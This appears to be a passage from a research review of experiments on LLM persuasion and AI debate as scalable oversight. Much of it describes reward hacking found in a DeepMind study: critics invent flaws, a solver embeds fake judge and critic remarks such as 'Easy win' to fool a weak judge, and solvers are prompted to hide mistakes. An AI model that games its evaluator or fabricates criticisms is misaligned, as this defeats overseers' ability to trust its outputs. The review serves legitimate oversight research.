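Confident wording doesn't explain the models' success. They used fewer hedges than people, but also fewer boosters (words such as "clearly") and maximizers (such as "absolutely"), and adjusting for all three did not reduce their lead. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports a conflicting result, in which the density of maximizers accounted for part of a model's advantage. So a prompt that makes a model drop its hedges may change how the text reads without making it more convincing.

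The best instruction also depends on the outcome. In a fourth study, on donations to Save the Children, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because earlier work had found information-dense conversations less effective at getting people to act. Compared with a control group, people gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. This study didn't compare prompts either, so it's unclear how much the choice of facts contributed to the gap.

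Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Winning the argument or sounding persuasive

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 debates, all on the trade-offs of government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine set-ups of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. The researchers gave each debater a left-wing or right-wing position. They also removed the models' content filters to stop them refusing political arguments, so the results may not hold for the models as companies normally offer them.

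They then ranked the 22 debaters in two ways. To measure subjective persuasiveness, they had 3,234 people compare pairs of four-turn excerpts and choose the more persuasive speaker. For what the paper calls logical persuasiveness, a debater lost if it conceded the opponent's opening claim or withdrew its own, and a debate in which neither happened was a draw. Both rankings use a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each debater's strength from pairwise wins, much as Elo ratings do.

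The nine model set-ups took the top nine places in the subjective ranking. In the logical ranking, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. That count comes from the paper's table; its text gives six. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' rhetorical polish does not reliably come with sound argument.

The logical ranking doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The models started in the top nine places, so their ranks could only fall, and their mean rank was still better than the students' (8.0 against 13.9). More importantly, a debater who never concedes can't lose, however bad the argument, and each model judged for itself whether it had conceded. The ranking may therefore measure refusal to concede more than logic. It would measure almost nothing under a prompt that forbids concessions, as the prompts in many debate experiments do.

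The subjective ranking partly reflects the instructions the models were given. Six of the nine set-ups generated many candidate sentences and then chose the most persuasive, using criteria such as tone, emotional impact and word choice. Three of these six also received a political persona and sample arguments from a database. With all of these additions, GPT-4o and Grok 3 came first and second for subjective persuasiveness but 13th and 14th in the logical ranking. However, GPT-4o with sentence selection alone ranked below plain GPT-4o on both lists.

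The study did not check whether claims were true, and it reports no significance tests. It is more useful for showing that two plausible measures of a good argument can give conflicting results, as they did when Carro and colleagues found that better-rated arguments lost more debates.

### What carries over to a judge

The people in these trials resemble the judge in a consultancy, who also hears one advocate and often can't check the claims. A consultant who lists many specific facts may well convince the judge, whether or not the facts are true. But if the consultant defends the right answer half the time, a more persuasive consultant can help and mislead the judge about equally. The two effects nearly cancelled out in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies. The political trials can't measure whether persuasion leads people to the right answer, because most of their questions don't have one.

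Judges also have more reason to resist persuasion than ordinary participants do. They know that the speaker may be defending a falsehood, and in some experiments they earn more for being right. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants did not know that the model had been told to persuade them, and they had nothing to gain or lose from their final rating.

Length limits in debates may remove much of the advantage of writing more. An unrestricted model in the 2026 trials wrote roughly 1,900 words, at 294 words a reply over about six and a half turns. A debater with three speeches of 100 to 150 words has 300 to 450 words in total, close to the roughly 350 that the restricted models wrote. An opponent can also attack a false statistic, but this uses up words, and a debater who makes several false claims in one speech may leave the opponent too few words to answer them all.

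A judge's prior knowledge also affects how easily they are persuaded. As a check on their method, Durmus and colleagues had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and readers' opinions barely changed. Judges in debate experiments usually know less about the question, so false arguments can sway them more easily.

Results from human participants are a poor guide to what persuades a model judge. Anthropic had models score the persuasiveness of the same kinds of argument, and the scores did not correlate well with people's ratings. Instructing a model to use more facts could therefore make its arguments more persuasive to people but not to a model judge, or the reverse.

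## Whether training to win overrides the wording of the prompt

The debaters and consultants in the earlier experiments were told to win, but the models were not trained on the verdicts. Developers can add that training, which makes whatever wins more common in a model's later answers. If the prompt asks for honesty but the judge rewards something else, training might gradually make the prompt's wording irrelevant.

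### Selecting and training debaters in 2024

Khan and colleagues (2024) approximated training by having debaters write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated as most persuasive. Judges who couldn't read the story under debate became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Selecting arguments doesn't change the debater model, however, so it will respond to the next prompt as it did before.

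Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, changed the model itself. They first trained Llama 3 8B on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. Copies of the model then debated each other about short stories, each defending an assigned answer. The model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training made it favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

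The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

Judges were about 4 percentage points more accurate after models were trained to debate (p < 10⁻⁶), even though the training never used the correct answers. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so hearing both sides seems to have mattered more than rebuttal.

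They found evidence that debate training encouraged stronger and more informative arguments than consultancy training did. But in their sample transcript, both copies of the fully trained model claim that the story "explicitly" states why a family is travelling. One gives the motive as missionary work and the other as money. The first copy's evidence is a line about building a community and having many children, which doesn't mention missionary work. In this debate, at least, training to win had not taught the model to hedge a doubtful claim.

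Neither study can show whether training overrides a prompt, because the prompt and the reward both favoured winning. Testing this would require a prompt that conflicts with the reward.

### A critic told to be honest but rewarded for winning

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran such a test at Google DeepMind. (Kenton also led the 2024 study of weak judges, which involved no training.) RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. Each debate had four steps:

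1. A solver wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. A critic read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. A weaker model read both and judged whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times.
4. The solver's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was $1-r$.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

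The critic worked under one of two prompts:

| | "Honest Broker" | "Incentive-Aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Put the truth before winning and help the judge | Give the strongest possible evidence against the solution |
| If the solution is wrong | Explain the one error that changes the answer | Explain the one error that changes the answer |
| If the critic finds no error | Confirm the solution | Don't call it correct; point the judge to the part that most needs checking |

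The prompts differ mainly in the last row, and neither tells the critic to invent an error.

Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but late in training they rarely did. Kenton and colleagues report that critics learned the same adversarial, nitpicking behaviour under both prompts. Late in training, critics sometimes pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, and sometimes complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. Complaints about ambiguity sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

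A critic can earn reward by objecting to a correct solution. If all eight votes would accept the solution, conceding earns the critic nothing, while an objection that changes one vote earns 0.125. The Honest Broker prompt describes misleading the judge as a direct failure of the critic's role, but the critic lost no reward for doing so.

A simplified model of training shows how this could erase the effect of the prompt. Let $p_t$ be the chance, after $t$ steps of training, that the critic objects to a correct solution instead of conceding. If each step shifts the odds in proportion to the extra reward $\Delta$ for objecting, then

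$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\eta\,\Delta\,t,$$

where $\eta$ is the speed of learning. The prompt affects only the starting chance $p_0$. In terms of character selection, it sets the initial weights of the honest reviewer and the advocate, and the rewards then change those weights.

Suppose critics start by objecting to 10% of correct solutions under the honest prompt and 90% under the other. By the time $\eta\Delta t$ reaches 5, they object to 94% and more than 99%, respectively. But if objecting and conceding earn the same reward, $\Delta$ is zero and the difference between the prompts never fades. Training also can't reward a behaviour that a prompt makes so rare that the model never tries it.

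The evidence that the two prompts led to the same behaviour is weak. Of the four debate runs in the main comparison, only one used the Incentive-Aligned prompt. The other three used different word limits. The claim also rests on reading transcripts, without counting the concessions under each prompt.

The published transcripts suggest that the critics kept some of the prompt's wording during training. More than halfway through, critics still used the phrase "the single, outcome-changing error", which appears in both prompts. One used it to introduce a real error, and another used it to attack a correct solution.

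In a third transcript, from 35% of the way through training, the critic finds no error and asks the judge to examine the solver's calculus. Kenton and colleagues call this a vague bluff, but it is close to the Incentive-Aligned prompt's instructions for when the critic can't find a mistake. The critic may still have been following those instructions at that stage.

The nitpicking probably doesn't come from an inability to recognise correct solutions. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or changed its verdict too rarely.

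### Prompts that order the model to mislead

In a harder test, Kenton and colleagues kept the reward the same but told the solver to work out the correct answer privately, then present a convincing solution with a hidden mistake and a wrong final answer.

At first, the solver obeyed, and accuracy was much lower than usual. Its deceptions were often clumsy. In one early solution, it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." In another, it ruled out every case it had considered and then answered 1024 anyway.

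With a prompt to give a wrong answer and convince the judge, training brought the solver's peak accuracy back to about the level reached with the ordinary prompt, both with and without a critic. Late in training, the solver ignored the instruction to be wrong and solved the problems. This makes sense if the judge accepts correct solutions more often than false ones, because the solver was rewarded only for convincing the judge.

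The result was less clear for critics. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, and told both the solver and the critic to mislead the judge. The solver's accuracy still recovered, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and other flaws throughout training, and the judge kept accepting these false criticisms.

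Only one of the two instructions in the misleading critic's prompt conflicted with the reward. The critic had to defend wrong solutions, which would lower its reward if the defence succeeded. It also had to invent flaws in correct solutions, which would raise its reward if the judge believed them. Training therefore gave the critic no incentive to stop inventing flaws.

Critics with the ordinary prompt also learned to bluff when they faced the weakened judge. They made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The misleading critic would therefore probably have fabricated some of its material whatever its prompt.

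But the judge's verdicts were less reliable with the misleading critic than with the ordinary one, so the starting prompt seems to have still had some effect after training. The researchers did not try the misleading critic with the normal judge, which might have caught more of the critic's fabrications and so trained it to stop making them.

The instructions that lasted were mostly those that the reward supported:

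| Instruction | Effect on reward | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Critic: confirm correct solutions | Conceding lowers it | Critics rarely concede |
| Solver: give a wrong answer | Wrong answers usually lower it | Solvers give correct answers as often as usual |
| Critic: invent flaws in correct solutions | Raises it if the judge is fooled | Critics keep inventing flaws |
| Critic: stay within the word limit | A penalty applies to extra words | The limit keeps critics from dominating |

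### How a solver without an opponent exploited the judge

Kenton and colleagues also trained a solver without a critic. It apparently received the same prompt, which describes a debate and warns that an opponent will look for errors. If so, the word "debate" can't explain the difference between the solvers trained with and without a critic.

The solver's rewards kept rising in training without a critic, but its accuracy reached a peak and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became a poorer guide to the truth. To measure this, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

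$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ count the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ count the wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this measure doesn't reward a judge for approving nearly everything.

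The solver learned to write remarks in its own solution as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. It also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

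In one example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile in order, at various times of day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, letter 8 is done. The question is how many orders are possible for the letters typed after lunch.

The solver counted the ways to leave some of the first seven letters in the pile and answered $2^7=128$. It assumed that letter 9 would be the first one typed after lunch. But the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is

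$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

After its argument, the solver added that "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic) and that the judge would find the logic clean. It also wrote "Easy win." The judge repeated the solver's steps, including the false assumption, and accepted the answer.

When trained with a critic, the solver did not develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two results. The solver's accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters more in practice because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

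The two-point gain is less certain than the researchers' estimate of a 99.9% chance that debate was better. They acknowledge that the estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Tests of two other changes suggest that neither is enough to keep a solver from exploiting the judge. Asking the solver to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and performance fell faster after the peak. In early tests, a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic.

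### Why critics needed a word limit

Critics could also exploit the judge's tendency to favour longer text. In early runs without a length limit, their critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the paper of the same name, that the solver's accuracy also collapsed.

The critic had an advantage because it could adapt its attack to a finished solution, whereas the solver had to prepare for any possible attack. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for every word over the limit. They did not limit the length of the critic's private reasoning.

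The limits prevented the collapse but did not make the critics' arguments careful. With a 150-word limit, critics used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy remained stable. When the researchers let the solver reply to a critic in front of the weakened judge, the solver also used capitals, bold text and accusations. The reply still made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. The judge focused more on the mathematics when it could compare the critique with a reply.

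A short word limit removes one way to exploit the judge, but it can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. If a proof fails only in an unusual case, the critic may need more than 100 words to describe the case and show why it changes the answer, while a confident false accusation takes far fewer.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, because only the solver's first answer matters once training ends. By this standard, it doesn't matter that critics stopped acting as honest brokers. They worry more about the critics' silly tactics, such as demanding that the judge reject a solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Such language takes up space that the critic could have used for a real objection.

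### Why Wells and colleagues saw more judge exploitation

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. In that work, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to make spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training.

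Both results are possible at once because a solver can learn from an unreliable judge, as long as the judge is more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. Suppose spurious objections make the judge reject 70% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, the judge is right only 45% of the time (0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90%). But a correct solution is three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the solver is rewarded for getting better at mathematics.

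Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of model and problems. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3 30B on easier problems, which it could already solve and judge almost perfectly. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In their own experiments, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all the weights.

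This explanation is plausible, since a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find. But the researchers did not test it by changing one factor at a time, and their results suggest two other factors, since the critics also exploited the judge when they had no word limit and bluffed more when the judge was weaker. The judge's ability also matters without training. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that debate did better than consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

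A useful experiment would run both teams' models on the same problems, with and without a word limit. If the limit removed most of the spurious objections from both teams' results, the choice of model would matter less than Kenton and colleagues suggest.

### Does the starting prompt stop mattering?

The 2026 runs are good evidence that reward can erase a prompt's initial effect. The strongest evidence comes from the solver told to give wrong answers, because its accuracy is easy to measure and recovered in several set-ups. The evidence about honest critics is weaker because it depends on a partly automated reading of transcripts.

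The recovery may also depend on the subject. In mathematics, even a weak judge can check some steps, so correct answers tend to get more reward. On a moral dilemma or a disputed policy, the judge may reward whichever answer sounds better, and training would then not move the model back towards the truth. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in such areas. All of their runs used Gemini models as both debaters and judge, so the judge may miss the same errors as the debaters.

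An order to deceive in the prompt is also a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge. The model has no habit of deceiving and can learn to disregard one instruction. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

The trained model still depends heavily on its prompt. The same weights produced both the solver and the critic, so the role prompt determined whether the model tried to solve a problem or attack a solution. Training reduced the effect of switching between two versions of the critic's prompt, but it probably increased the effect of switching between the critic and solver roles.

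Researchers could test what the critic's training changed by giving the trained model correct solutions and simply asking it to check them, without mentioning a debate or an opponent. If it still objected to most of them, training would have made the model more adversarial in general. If it confirmed them, it would have learned to be adversarial only in response to the debate prompt, and that framing would affect its honesty more after training than before.
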